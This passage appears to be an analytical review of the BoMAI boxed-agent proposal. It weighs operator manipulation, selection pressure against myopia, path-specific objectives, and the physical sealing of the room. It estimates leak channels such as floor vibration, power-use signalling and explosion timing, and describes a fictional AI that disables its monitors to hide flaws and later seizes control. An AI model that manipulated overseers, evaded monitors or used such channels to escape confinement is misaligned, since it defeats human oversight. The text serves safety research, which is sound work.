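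The two effects differ in how easily people can check them. If the agenda recommends a compound, a laboratory can test it, and the researcher learns something about the next proposal if the compound fails. There is no such test for a worldview about how much people should trust the agent, and the researcher may give it up only after it has influenced many of his decisions. So a cautious laboratory might ask only for answers that somebody can test, and have outsiders read each transcript before anyone acts on it. The agent would have no incentive to influence these readers if they couldn't change the episode's rewards. But they would be reading text that the agent had optimized to persuade somebody much like them.

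### Repairing the design after each failure

Cohen and colleagues say that deception by the agent isn't a dangerous failure, so the designers can "tinker until it works", as people already do with AI systems that misbehave. They add that tinkering isn't a solution to a failure that threatens humanity's existence. On the forum, Cohen took the same view of hypnosis. He thought the designers' ability to keep trying mattered more than the chance that his proposed monitor would work the first time.

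Dai replied that repetition is itself a risk. The agent might have several ways to take over the operator's mind, some of them catastrophic for the world. If the designers block the method used in the first incident and run the agent again, they are more likely to meet a catastrophic one than if they switch to an entirely different design. Dai granted that blocking the method and rerunning the agent is more likely to produce useful answers in the end.

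Suppose there are 100 methods, one of them is catastrophic, and the agent is equally likely to use any method that the designers haven't blocked. If the designers stop after the first incident, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Fifty rounds of repair raise it to 50%. But if only one method in a million is catastrophic, fifty rounds bring the chance to just 1 in 20,000. Repetition multiplies the risk of a single round, and Cohen and Dai disagreed about how large that risk is. Cohen said Dai's reasoning didn't seem right to him, again because nothing pushes the agent towards the catastrophic methods, and he hoped other people would comment. A good repair could also block many methods at once, which would reduce the number of rounds.

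The example optimistically assumes that the designers notice every incident. Their main witness is the operator, and if the agent has won him over, he will report that the session went well. Suppose 90 of the 100 methods leave visible signs and 10 don't. The designers block each visible method when it appears and stop when the sessions look normal. If capture still earns the agent more than honest work, the agent must be using one of the 10 hidden methods. The designers can't distinguish this from a case where the repairs made honest work the better option, because the sessions look the same in both.

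*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a fictional example of this in a trained system called Alex. Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work by disabling the systems that monitor it. Its developers train against the cases they catch, which makes Alex better at avoiding misbehaviour they could plausibly catch, until they stop seeing any. Unlike BoMAI, Alex wants things beyond the current episode, and in the story it eventually seizes control. The story isn't evidence that this happens, but correction removes the behaviour that people can see, and that filtering doesn't depend on what the system wants.

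### Selection across many episodes

People can also favour long-run influence without correcting anything, by keeping the versions of the agent that please them. Suppose two versions of BoMAI differ only in how they break ties. On easy questions, several texts would earn the maximum reward of 1, and one version chooses the most flattering of them. On hard questions, an honest answer earns 0.6 from an ordinary operator and 0.8 from one who has been listening to flattery for a month. Neither version ever gives up reward in the current episode. But after 50 episodes the flattering version has the higher average, because it has made its operators more generous, and a laboratory that keeps the higher-scoring version will keep that one.

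Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection of this sort can undo myopia. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it didn't exist. Myopic training is meant to hide the incentive to change the world now so that rewards are easier to get later. Their experiments added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%.

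One test was a game that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time, earning −0.5 per round, and a far-sighted one should cooperate and earn 0. Cooperation corresponds to grooming the operator, since the learner gives up reward now for a better situation later. In the other test, a learner predicted two random numbers, and the best forecast for each was zero. If it forecast more than 0.5 for one of them, it lost accuracy, but the other number stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict.

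Ordinary myopic learners almost never acted on either incentive. With population-based training they often did, especially when the population was large (the researchers used 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and selection was frequent. The reward and the myopia of the individual learners stayed the same.

Part of the explanation is that the selection process measures results over a longer period than any learner does. But cooperation also survived when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns 0.5 and the process copies it. At the next step, its earlier defection reduces its earnings to −0.5, which puts it below the cooperators. Selection favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before.

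A third result involved no selection among learners. Q-learning, a standard method in which the learner estimates what each action is worth, settled on cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though it counted only the current reward. The learner couldn't see its previous move. Since it usually repeated that move, it mostly defected in the bad situation that defection creates, so the two actions came to look equally good. This required one artificial memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, the learner always ended up defecting.

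Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The simulation was built so that users became more interested in whatever topic the system put at the top, and used the service more if they liked it. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, selection every 10 steps made the recommenders accurate sooner and the users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate. Below that level, selection was associated with less drift than usual. The simulation is crude, and the result held only if the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

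### What carries over to an agent that plans

The Q-learning failure probably doesn't apply to BoMAI. The Q-learner had no record of its earlier actions, so it couldn't separate their effects from the effect of its present action. BoMAI keeps the whole record, and its world-models take the sequence of actions as input, so a good model can learn that the operator is generous today because of what BoMAI printed last week. BoMAI then treats last week's output as fixed and chooses the best text for today.

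The results on selection apply to the choices that the definition of BoMAI leaves open. The planning rule cannot drift, because the agent recalculates its policy in each episode. But someone has to choose the space penalty, the episode length, the exploration rate, the tie-breaking rule and the operators. If the designers make these choices by looking at average rewards over many episodes, they are doing slowly and by hand what population-based training did in the experiments. Choosing among a handful of versions a few times a year would exert much weaker pressure than repeated selection among 1,000 learners.

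A trained approximation of BoMAI would be more exposed to this problem, because its developers would probably tune it automatically over many runs. The tuning could reward the system for what happens over a hundred episodes, even if the system passed every check on its stated objective, which covers one episode at a time.

### The amnesia antechamber and fresh operators

Cohen and colleagues included the drug in the 2019 design to make the stored-reward model (the hypothesis that reward is whatever the computer's memory finally holds) slow to compute, not to stop the operator from carrying anything out. They needed this because the prior at that time penalized slow world-models. The stored-reward model has to simulate events up to a year after each reward, including what the agent will do in later episodes. Whenever it predicts one of these actions wrongly, it has to rewind and repeat the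 work.

A random draw at the end of each episode ensures that the model keeps guessing wrongly. But a clever model could avoid rewinding if the result of the draw had no effect, so Cohen and colleagues let the draw decide whether the operator forgets the session. A model that can ignore whether he forgets evidently isn't tracking what he remembers when he leaves the room, and they concluded that such a model is benign anyway. Once the prior penalized memory instead of time, the argument no longer needed a drug to make the operator forget.

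The antechamber would have protected the outside world poorly. If the operator takes the drug with probability one half after each session, the chance that he forgets all of ten sessions is 1 in 1,024. When he forgets, he loses the useful answer along with the harmful worldview, and the laboratory can recover the answer only if somebody reads the record. The drug might also erase his memory of the conversation but leave a feeling of trust that the conversation produced.

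Forgetting would even help the agent in one way, because BoMAI keeps its record of what worked on the operator, while he faces the same methods each time as if they were new. Cohen's hopes for repeated sessions depend on operators getting better at dismissing bad reasoning, which they can't do if they forget.

Changing operators is more practical, and Krueger and colleagues tested something close to it. In "context swapping", the learners rotate through copies of the environment, so a learner that improves its surroundings leaves the benefit to the next one. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in both simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one case, with 10 learners and selection at every step. The equivalent for BoMAI would be to rotate operators among the versions being compared. A version that grooms its operator would then raise its rivals' scores instead of its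 own.

In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably affect the drift that came with selection. The copies of the environment had developed differently, so the best behaviour in one was no longer the best in another. Operators would differ in the same way. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other, which would be hard to ensure when operators work in the same laboratory and can talk about their sessions. Rotation also increases the number of people who carry something out of the room. Twenty operators with one session each are probably less devoted than one operator with twenty sessions, but an idea that spreads easily can start spreading from any of the twenty.

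### Removing the incentive without a room

Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that leaves the agent free to affect people and changes how it scores its plans. The designer first marks some part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is manipulable and that nobody can say well enough what state it ought to be in. A user's preferences are the standard example. The agent then maximizes only the part of its reward that doesn't come through changes in the delicate part. This path-specific objective is the expected value of

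$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where *U* is the total reward, *a* is the action under consideration and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. **Z** with the subscript *ā* stands for the values that the delicate part would have taken if the agent had chosen a default action *ā* instead. The agent counts every other effect of *a* as usual.

In their toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long way earns 1 because the ice cream melts, and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river to take the short way. If his position is treated as delicate, the agent scores each plan as though he had stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way. But if he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it still uses an advantage of this kind when something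 else creates it.

Applying this to BoMAI's operator would remove an incentive that the room leaves in place. In the earlier example of a ten-step episode, honest work earned 7.0, while one step of persuasion at 0.3 followed by nine steps at 1.0 earned 9.3. If the agent has to score the persuasion plan as though the operator's generosity had not changed, the last nine steps count for 0.7 each and the plan earns only 6.6, so the agent does the honest work.

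It is hard to decide what to mark as delicate, because a good explanation also works by changing the operator's mind. If the designer holds all the operator's beliefs fixed, the agent gets no credit at step 8 for an argument that the operator can follow only because of what he learned at step 3. The designer would have to hold the operator's generosity fixed and let his understanding change, but the operator may be more generous because he understands more. Farquhar and colleagues list drawing such boundaries among the main obstacles in real settings, and call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. It is also hard to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot establish this without further assumptions, although a designer who can simulate the whole system can calculate it.

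Farquhar and colleagues also ran the news simulation 100 times with three ways of estimating the default. One simulated a recommender that chose articles at random, another assumed a simple rule for how tastes develop on their own, and the last kept users' preferences unchanged from the start. All three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with about the same accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping looked effective early on because it slowed learning, but it later made the systems more accurate and led to more drift in the end.

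Preferences still drifted under every method, including one that recommended articles at random, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate system shows them the same topics more often, so it causes more drift than a random one even when it has no incentive to. The researchers also describe a harder case, in which the article that most interests a user would also radicalize him. An agent that aims only to interest him would then reliably radicalize him. Dai's worldview is such a case if the texts that best satisfy an operator are also the ones he most wants to pass on.

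The room puts everything outside it off limits for the length of an episode, so the designer doesn't have to draw a detailed diagram of the world or decide which parts of it are delicate. A path-specific objective requires the designer to do both, but it can protect the operator while he is still reading. Combining the room with such an objective would be awkward for BoMAI as Cohen and colleagues define it, because its world-model need not contain any part that a designer could identify as the operator's opinions and hold fixed.

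## Checking whether the room keeps information in

The arguments so far depend on no information crossing the walls while the door is shut. A commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that the builder has to ensure this and can't assume it just because the room has one door. The builder has to find and block every other way out, and has to suppose that the agent has already won over the operator. Cohen replied with a design, which Cohen and colleagues developed in an appendix to their 2020 paper and kept almost unchanged in 2021.

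### The room from the inside out

The room has five layers, with airtight doors through them:

1. A glass box holds the operator, who has nothing with him except his clothes.
2. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass.
3. A concrete box surrounds the near-vacuum. The computer is in its inner wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart.
4. A second near-vacuum surrounds the concrete.
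5. A second concrete box encloses everything, with a Faraday cage around it. This is a conducting shell that blocks radio and similar waves.

The operator types without touching anything outside the glass. Lasers in the inner concrete wall shine through his box, and he enters text and rewards by blocking the beams. On the forum, Cohen imagined a few dozen beams in a row, with the operator blocking two at once for each keystroke. Even twelve beams would give 66 pairs, enough for letters, digits and punctuation. Another beam serves as the exit button.

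Sensors monitor the pressure in both near-vacuums. If it rises in either, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider his job much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, but they don't estimate how often a sensor might fail. When the operator blocks the exit beam, the system disarms the explosives, lets air into the near-vacuums and unlocks the doors.

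The sensors would detect a hole in the glass or somebody breaking in to change the rewards. But people outside would notice an explosion, so an operator who broke the glass at a chosen second of a three-hour session could convey about 13 bits by his timing. The agent would gain nothing from this, because the blast also ends its rewards, but a strict count of the information leaving the room has to include those bits.

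### Three physical assumptions

Cohen and colleagues make three assumptions about physics:

- Information can travel only by matter waves (vibrations such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only his body and clothes.
- He can't control his emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

The second assumption limits how much energy the operator has for sending a signal. A resting person gives off roughly 100 watts, or about a million joules over three hours, and a builder can design the room for that amount.

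The aim is to stop the operator from communicating more than X bits to the outside during an episode, enough to pick out one of 2 to the power X messages. Cohen and colleagues don't give a value for X, and a safe one depends on who is listening. Ten bits give a stranger only about two letters of text, but they can tell a helper who already has a list of 1,024 plans which one to follow. The agent has no incentive to prepare such a list in an earlier episode, though an operator devoted to the agent might write one himself.

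### Vibration through the support

The hardest channel to close is the one that holds the glass box up. Unless the room is in orbit, at least one solid support has to cross the near-vacuums, and the operator could tap on the floor in code. He could also send a few isolated pulses or a precise amount of heat. Cohen and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Vibrations of very low frequency can't carry a given amount of information within the time available.
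2. The operator lacks the energy to produce vibrations of very high frequency.
3. The builder therefore has to deal only with a finite band of frequencies in between.
4. The part of the support next to the glass weakens vibrations in this band, and the part next to the concrete adds enough random noise to bury whatever is left.

To weaken a vibration, they suggest detecting it at one point and producing an opposite wave further along, as noise-cancelling headphones do. This would work perfectly if the support had no thickness. In a real support, the vibration varies across the support's width, so they would alternate the cancelling with long, narrow sections that even out the vibration. They call the design of this part an interesting engineering problem that they don't aim to solve rigorously.

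A standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley formula, gives an idea of what the noise can achieve. If the band has width *B*, the signal has power *S* and the noise has power *N*, the support can carry at most

$$C = B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per second. Suppose the band is 1,000 hertz wide and the session lasts three hours. If the signal has a millionth of the power of the noise, at most about 16 bits get out. If it has a billionth, the limit is about 0.016 bits. A very small X therefore seems achievable, provided that the equipment works for the whole session and nobody outside can predict the noise and subtract it.

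Cohen and colleagues also consider some stranger ways information could escape. Neutrinos pass through almost everything, and a person blocks very slightly more of them than air does, so a sufficiently accurate detector could in theory show where the operator is standing. But a typical person blocks one neutrino every few years. Muons, another kind of particle, would also pass through the room unless lead on the outer wall blocked them. The gravitational waves from the operator's movements are far too weak to detect. Cohen and colleagues regard all of these as distractions from the problem of vibration.

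### Equipment inside the walls

Signals could come from the equipment as well as the operator. A commenter listed the computer, its power supply, the cooling, the air supply and the input and output equipment. Cohen replied that the computer and its power supply are in the inner concrete wall, so the second near-vacuum and the Faraday cage separate them from the outside. He would allow an oxygen tank in the room, and for cooling he suggested "maybe some ice on the floor".

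The ice is a reasonable way to cool the operator, whose body heat would melt about 3 kilograms of it in three hours. A computer drawing 100 kilowatts would produce enough heat to melt more than three tonnes in the same time. The concrete might absorb much of this heat. A pipe could carry it away instead, but the pipe would be another route for information across the outer near-vacuum.

The appendix concludes only that the room can hide the operator's behaviour. The computer also produces sound, so the support across the outer near-vacuum would need the same treatment as the one under the glass. Cohen suggested capping the computer's power use, which limits how much noise the builder has to add. The cap would not be enough if the computer drew power through a cable, because its power use could still vary below the cap. Choosing between two levels once a second would send 10,800 bits in three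 hours. BoMAI as defined chooses only its text, but a practical system might learn to vary its power use, so a battery inside the wall would be safer.

The commenter who asked for the requirement to be clearer also suggested a "cryptographic box", in which the AI's only output is text. If the program runs in encrypted form, the machine can carry out the same operations whatever the encrypted data contain. The agent would then have little control over the computer's heat or power use.

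Replacing the operator with a machine makes the room harder to seal, as Cohen noted about his own example, a protein-synthesizing machine. It may have far more energy than a person, and it handles chemicals, so the assumptions about what a person can do with their body and clothes don't cover it.

### Channels that nobody knows about

The assumption about how information travels covers only the channels that physicists know. Cohen said that if people discovered another channel, they would shut BoMAI down or change the room. He added that if BoMAI discovered one first, nobody outside could detect a signal sent through it until people discovered the channel too. The commenter replied that nobody would need to detect the signal, because an unknown channel might move matter or feed into a known channel. Cohen agreed that his remark had been hasty. He still thought it unlikely that other channels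 exist, and quite unlikely that an isolated person or computer could use one.

They also disagreed about what a proof could establish. The commenter thought it was a bad idea to build a box to hold a superintelligent AI, because that meant trying to outsmart it. Cohen felt comfortable relying on a proof that something is physically impossible. The commenter replied that such a proof only holds under some model of physics, and that the AI may understand physics better than we do. For all we know, he said, it could escape with an Alcubierre drive, a hypothetical means of travelling faster than light. Cohen answered that he considered it extremely likely that a person or computer with a limited energy budget can't transmit information in any way he hadn't listed.

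Cohen seems right about new physics. Physicists have studied everyday energies thoroughly, so they would probably have noticed any effect that a person could produce by moving around in a glass box. Ordinary mistakes are a bigger worry. A door seal may be faulty, or the noise generator may repeat itself, and a proof about the design doesn't cover faults in the actual room.

Isolating an agent by software alone leaves more room for such mistakes. Software isolation relies on rules that restrict what a program can do, but the hardware may still have a route to a network, and an agent that can run commands can look for a gap in those rules. BoMAI's computer has no network connection, and BoMAI can only print text.

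### Whether the box has to be secure

The same commenter argued that, in general, the box doesn't have to be secure if the AI has no incentive to get out, and the AI doesn't have to be safe if it can't get out, though it then won't be very useful.

The first half of this dilemma treats the agent's motives as independent of the room. BoMAI has no reason to influence the outside world because the room prevents outside events from affecting its rewards in time. If the room leaks, BoMAI may have a reason again. The second half overlooks the end of the episode, when the operator can leave with a useful answer. Cohen drew a similar contrast with the "AI box" experiments, in which a person plays a confined AI that tries to talk its way out. That AI has a direct channel to the outside world, whereas BoMAI has none during an episode.

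Cohen attributes the design's safety to the agent having no goals in the outside world, "which it lacks if and only if the box is secure". The safety theorem also depends on the box being secure. It relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that every sufficiently accurate non-benign world-model uses more memory than the true one. But if the agent's text can change rewards in the same episode through the outside world, the true world-model is itself non-benign. It can't use more memory than itself, so the assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies.

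### When a leak is worth using

A leak helps the agent only if a signal gets out, somebody or something outside acts on it, and the result gets back in and raises the rewards before the last step. Stopping the agent's influence in either direction removes the incentive, though a signal that only gets out could still do harm by accident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode has 100 steps. Honest work earns a reward of 60, and persuading the operator to be generous earns 95. A plan that acts through the outside world earns 99 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. At a 70% chance of success, the outside plan has an expected reward of 69.3, more than honest work but less than persuasion. The agent therefore persuades the operator and doesn't attempt the outside plan.

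Now suppose the designers want the agent to do honest work, so they train the operator until persuasion is worth only 50. If the outside plan has a 70% chance of success, it is now the agent's best option. Honest work is the best option only if that chance is below about 61%.

| Chance that the outside plan works | Expected reward of the plan | Best option if persuasion earns 95 | Best option if persuasion earns 50 |
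|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Persuasion | Honest work |
| 50% | 49.5 | Persuasion | Honest work |
| 70% | 69.3 | Persuasion | Outside plan |
| 97% | 96.0 | Outside plan | Outside plan |

The table assumes that training the operator doesn't affect the outside plan. This is plausible for a leak through the computer's power cable, but a plan that needs the operator to tap on the floor also depends on persuading him. If training him cuts that plan's chance of success from 70% to 40%, the plan is worth 39.6 and the agent does honest work. Training the operator is therefore most dangerous when information can leak without his help.

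A builder also can't treat the 61% as a safety margin. The figure applies to the best plan the agent can find, and an agent that knows more about the room than its builder may find one the builder would have given no chance of working.

### An easily persuaded operator as a safety valve

A commenter on the forum argued that most of the design's safety comes from the operator being easy to manipulate. He saw "wireheading", which means getting the reward by taking control of its source instead of doing the task, as a safety valve, because the agent will never try anything harder than its easiest route to the reward. If the designers send in an operator who is reluctant to give full reward and hard to manipulate, he argued, they remove this protection and give the agent a strong incentive to gain whatever power it needs.

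In the example, this argument holds for outside plans with about a 61% to 96% chance of success. The operator's weakness prevents an escape attempt that the agent would otherwise make. The valve also suits a myopic agent better than one with a long horizon. After capturing its operator, an agent that counts rewards forever still has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, while BoMAI needs the operator's generosity to last only until the end of the episode.

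Cohen rejected the argument. If the commenter was right, he wrote, "the setup is not safe". He agreed that the commenter's conclusion would follow if the box were not secure, but argued that in a secure box the outside plan has no chance of success, so the valve has nothing to prevent. He also doubted that a commitment to give the agent high reward if it "jumps through a few hoops" would save an insecure setup.

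A numerical example supports his doubt. Suppose the operator promises generous rewards after a few easy tasks, so that the agent can count on a total reward of 97. An outside plan with a 99% chance of success has an expected reward slightly over 98, so the agent still prefers it. BoMAI has no reward level at which it stops seeking more. The commenter had made an exception for a related case, in which an agent goes to great lengths to raise its certainty of a reward from 99.98% to 99.99%. The agent would have nothing to gain outside only if the operator promised a reward of 1 at every step regardless of what the agent printed, but then the rewards couldn't steer it towards useful work.

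The commenter also thought that with the valve in place, the agent could safely explore for itself instead of relying on the mentor. Cohen replied with roughly his original reason for using a mentor, which was that an agent exploring for itself would try every computable policy until it died, including those of other simple general AIs. The valve doesn't prevent this, because an agent that explores to gain information isn't looking for the easiest reward.

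Relying on an easily persuaded operator to give the agent less reason to exploit a leak is a poor basis for the design, because it works only while the operator is a bad judge. Cohen's proposed monitor, who watches the operator and can cancel the rewards he gives, reduces the reward the agent can get through persuasion. This pushes the agent towards honest work if the room is sealed, but may push it towards any leak that exists. Designers who plan to keep improving the operator's resistance to persuasion until the answers are good therefore need confidence in the seal before they start.

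### A real seal and a believed one

Another commenter wondered whether the box has to work, or whether it might be enough for the agent to believe that it does. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "properly unambitious" if influencing the outside world is in fact useless to it, and they also require that its world-model reflect this.

If the agent wrongly believed the room was sealed, that would give some protection. An agent that sees no use in outside plans won't make any, even if one would succeed. The space penalty would also favour this belief. If the true, leaky model needs 10 more memory cells than the sealed one and β is 0.1, as in the earlier example, the sealed model starts with ten billion times the weight of the leaky one.

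The belief lasts only until the agent sees enough evidence against it. For example, the operator might tap on the floor, hear somebody tap back and type this to the agent. If each such observation favours the leaky model by 32 to 1, seven of them would put it ahead. The agent would then plan with the leaky model, which correctly represents the outside world as able to affect its rewards.

It is less serious if the agent wrongly believes that a sealed room leaks. The agent may waste a session getting the operator to send signals that never leave the room, but it loses reward, and the failed attempts are evidence against the leak. The harm stays in the room unless the operator keeps trying to send the signals after leaving.

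A designer who relied on the agent's false belief would have to keep it from discovering the leak while still asking it to draw good conclusions about everything else. This would get harder as the agent became more capable. Relying on that belief would also not prevent accidental effects, because text that leaks out of the room can influence people whether or not the agent expects it to.

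## Deciding whether the design is worth its costs

Even if the room works as intended and the agent comes to believe that it does, a laboratory still needs a reason to build one. Nobody can run the algorithm at a useful scale, and using the room is expensive and slow. The agent also works only for rewards that somebody can give before the door opens, which rules out much of what people would want from it.

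### An algorithm that nobody can run

The agent's list of world-models is enormous because it has to include the true one. The agent also compares every possible policy for the episode. Even with only two texts to choose from at each step, a 100-step episode would have about 10³⁰ possible sequences of texts.

Cohen and colleagues reply that "one cannot conceive of AlphaZero before minimax". Minimax is a rule for perfect play in a two-player game. The player considers every continuation to the end, assumes the opponent always makes the most damaging reply, and picks the move with the best result. No computer can do this for chess or Go. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays both better than any person by examining a small share of the continuations and using a neural network to judge the positions they lead to.

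Minimax led to AlphaZero, which shows that an unusable algorithm can guide people to a usable one. But AlphaZero only had to match minimax's good play, which anybody can check by playing against it. A usable version of BoMAI would have to keep BoMAI's lack of a motive to seek power outside the box. Good answers don't demonstrate that, because an agent with the motive could print the same research agenda as one without it.

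The reply holds only if the usable system chooses its texts solely for the current episode's reward, even though its developers train it over many episodes. The system must also expect no benefit from outside events, although a neural network has no short tape whose length a designer could penalize. Its planning must contain no parts with aims of their own. In the comments under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen expected a method that samples continuations to replace the exhaustive search. He thought such approximations would most plausibly break the safety result by allowing "optimization daemons", sub-programs that pursue their own goals. He was content to leave that research for later.

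He also suggested, under the label "Epistemic status: shady", that the theorems might carry over to an agent with limited computing power. The agent would consider only world-models that run within some number of steps, and the best of these would replace the truth in the proofs. The agent would then become benign much sooner. But the operator's typing would still come from the real world, so even the best of these models would keep making small errors. The Space Requirements Assumption covers only models that are accurate over the whole future, so it would not cover this one.

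Paul Christiano asked why anyone with such a good model of physics wouldn't just simulate the operator and give the simulated person a long time to think, which seemed to him both safer and more useful. Cohen answered that the agent would do well long before its model was perfect, since people reach human-level performance with very rough models of each other. Christiano then compared the two methods by usefulness per unit of computation. He argued that if the agent evaluates 2ᵐ sequences in an episode of *m* steps, 2ᵐ simulated people could divide up the same search and do at least as well, and would probably find a smarter approach.

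Cohen considered the design "basically a straight reinforcement learner with a weird prior", so he thought it had the potential to be quite competitive. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it doesn't address the drawbacks of using it in a sealed room.

### The price of the room

Cohen and colleagues describe the room as elaborate but "well within the budget of a nation or a large company". They don't estimate its price, but the time needed may matter more than the cost of construction. If a room hosts two three-hour sessions on each of 250 working days, the agent gets 500 episodes a year. At that rate, the true world-model in the earlier example would overtake a cruder one after about 665 episodes (16 months) with a moderate space penalty, or nearly 4,000 episodes (eight years) with a severe one. An expert would be locked in the room for every session.

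Several rooms could contribute to one shared record and shorten the wait, but the proofs cover only a single sequence of episodes.

### A cancer proposal that needs a laboratory test

A researcher might ask for a compound that shrinks a certain kind of tumour, which takes six months to test. The test result can't set the reward, because he has to leave the room to get it. If the computer waited for the result before recording a reward, the agent's text could affect, through the laboratory, a reward that the agent counts. The agent would then have a control incentive on the researcher, the technicians and whoever reports the result. If its best compound had a 10% chance of working, a text with more than a 10% chance of getting somebody to falsify the result would be a better plan.

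In a commenter's example of the same limit, the agent recommends wind farms, which look good to the operator but kill birds, so pests multiply. An AI that was still running could adjust its advice, but this one has stopped, and nobody can punish it for bad advice.

This is only partly right, because at the next session the operator can type in what happened. The agent then has better data about wind farms or compounds, and the operator has better standards for judging its next answer. The agent receives the outcome as an observation, which never changes the reward for the earlier proposal. When it makes that proposal, it still has no incentive that depends on how the test turns out.

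Cohen's plan for cancer relies on this. He would send in "an eminent cancer researcher" to get a proposal, and the researcher would then leave to test it. If the proposal proved worthless, the researcher would still return knowing something about an approach that failed. Cohen thought a correct idea would probably appear after enough rounds, because each proposal has to look plausible to a better-trained evaluator.

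The number of rounds depends on how much the researcher learns from each failure. Suppose 1,000 wrong proposals look as convincing to him as the right one. If a failed test rules out only the proposal that failed, he needs about 500 tests on average, or 250 years at six months each. If each failure teaches him to recognize half of the remaining wrong proposals, he needs about ten tests, or five years.

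The researcher could run fewer tests by asking the agent what is wrong with its proposal, but this leads to Wei Dai's exponentially growing tree of arguments. Each time he finds that an answer is bad, he also has to ask for another and repeat the process from there.

Cancer research is a fairly favourable case because a laboratory test can settle a line of argument without further debate. Cohen also wanted to ask the agent how to make a safe AGI that works without a box, and in the next episode ask why that design would fail. Nobody has an equally safe way to test such a design, so the operators would have to rely much more on the agent's arguments.

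### How long an episode should last

The papers don't recommend an episode length. A longer episode allows harder tasks and gives the researcher time to question a proposal and get a revised one while the agent still has a reason to improve it. Dai raised the possibility of very long episodes in which several people evaluate an answer together.

But a longer episode also makes persuasion more worthwhile and worsens leaks. The support that let out about 16 bits in three hours would let out about 3,700 in a month, and a plan that needs a week to produce results outside the box could do so before the episode ends. Planning also becomes harder, since doubling the number of steps squares the number of sequences to compare.

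An episode can last longer without including more messages. Ten messages spread over three days would let the operator check each answer carefully without giving the agent more text to persuade him with. But he would need reference books and a bed, and Cohen and colleagues designed the glass box for a person with nothing but his clothes. The extra hours would also give information more time to leak. If the operator can judge an answer in an afternoon, there is little reason to accept these risks.

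### Competitors and owners

Christiano's complaint that the agent's answers only look good was also about competition. He imagined using the agent in a complicated world where other people have "more liberal AI advisors", and expected that he would quickly fall behind them. Cohen again answered by pointing to safe adjustments to the setup and extended versions of the design, such as the boxed debate.

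These answers address the quality of the advice more than how quickly competitors could improve. A rival could reward an agent directly for sales or laboratory results, and the agent would learn from everything that worked. BoMAI's users would have to wait for a person to leave the box, find out what happened and return.

The commenter who raised wind power predicted that the owners would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously in the real world. The owners would then be seeking the power that the design keeps the agent from seeking. Cohen replied that operators wouldn't discard the safeguards if they believed that doing so would wipe out humanity. He added that running BoMAI puts no extra pressure on anyone to try a dangerous AI, and that any incentive to do so already existed.

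The commenter answered that the problem for any operator is other operators, and gave China and the United States as an example. Cohen asked what could solve such a race besides technical proposals and multilateral treaties, and thought people could work on these one at a time. The commenter suggested other possibilities, including preventing the creation of AI and creating so many AIs that they balance each other.

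Cohen is right that a technical design doesn't have to solve international competition. His first reply is weaker, because it assumes the owners believe in the danger. An owner who doubts the danger could remove the restrictions from a working BoMAI without a new algorithm. He could give the operator a phone or have the agent count rewards over many episodes. Every good answer from inside the room would also make him more curious about what the agent could do outside.

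### Variants that use real outcomes

Cohen's original idea ties the reward to the accuracy of the operator's forecast. Someone grades the forecast after the door opens, so outside outcomes affect the reward. In the real world, the agent's text can influence what the operator does after leaving, which can change the outcome and therefore the score. Cohen keeps this influence out of the agent's beliefs by preventing the part of each world-model that predicts the outcome from reading the agent's answer.

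His sample questions are about whether a particular chemical will suppress a particular target. No text can change the chemistry, although somebody could misreport the result. But if the question were whether a clinical trial will begin by June, the operator could make that happen. The agent still wouldn't try to cause this, but its predictions would be wrong whenever its own text influenced the outcome.

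In 2021, Cohen and colleagues developed the idea into the variant in which the operator ends each episode with a forecast instead of typing rewards. A separate log records which earlier events happened. The agent predicts the log as a plain sequence, without considering its own actions, so it doesn't believe it can rig the results. It does model how its texts affect the operator's forecast. If the agent expects an event with probability *q* and the operator gives it probability *c*, the agent's expected score is

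$$q\log c+(1-q)\log(1-c)$$

which is highest when *c* equals *q*. With *q* at 0.3, moving the operator from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.61. The agent therefore gains by passing on its own best forecast.

This variant keeps actions separate from outside outcomes only in the agent's model. It still needs the room, and probably the space penalty, because somebody could alter a stored forecast just as they could alter a stored reward. A builder would also have to decide who chooses the events. If the operator chooses them during the conversation, the agent could lead him towards easy ones. A forecast of 99.9% that the sun will rise tomorrow scores almost 0, the maximum, but teaches him nothing. Someone could instead draw the events at random from a list that the agent can't influence.

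In the boxed debate, the judge answers yes or no before the door opens, and no later outcome affects either debater's reward. A laboratory result therefore can't correct his verdict, and the debaters, like BoMAI, are rewarded for convincing him.

### Myopia without the room

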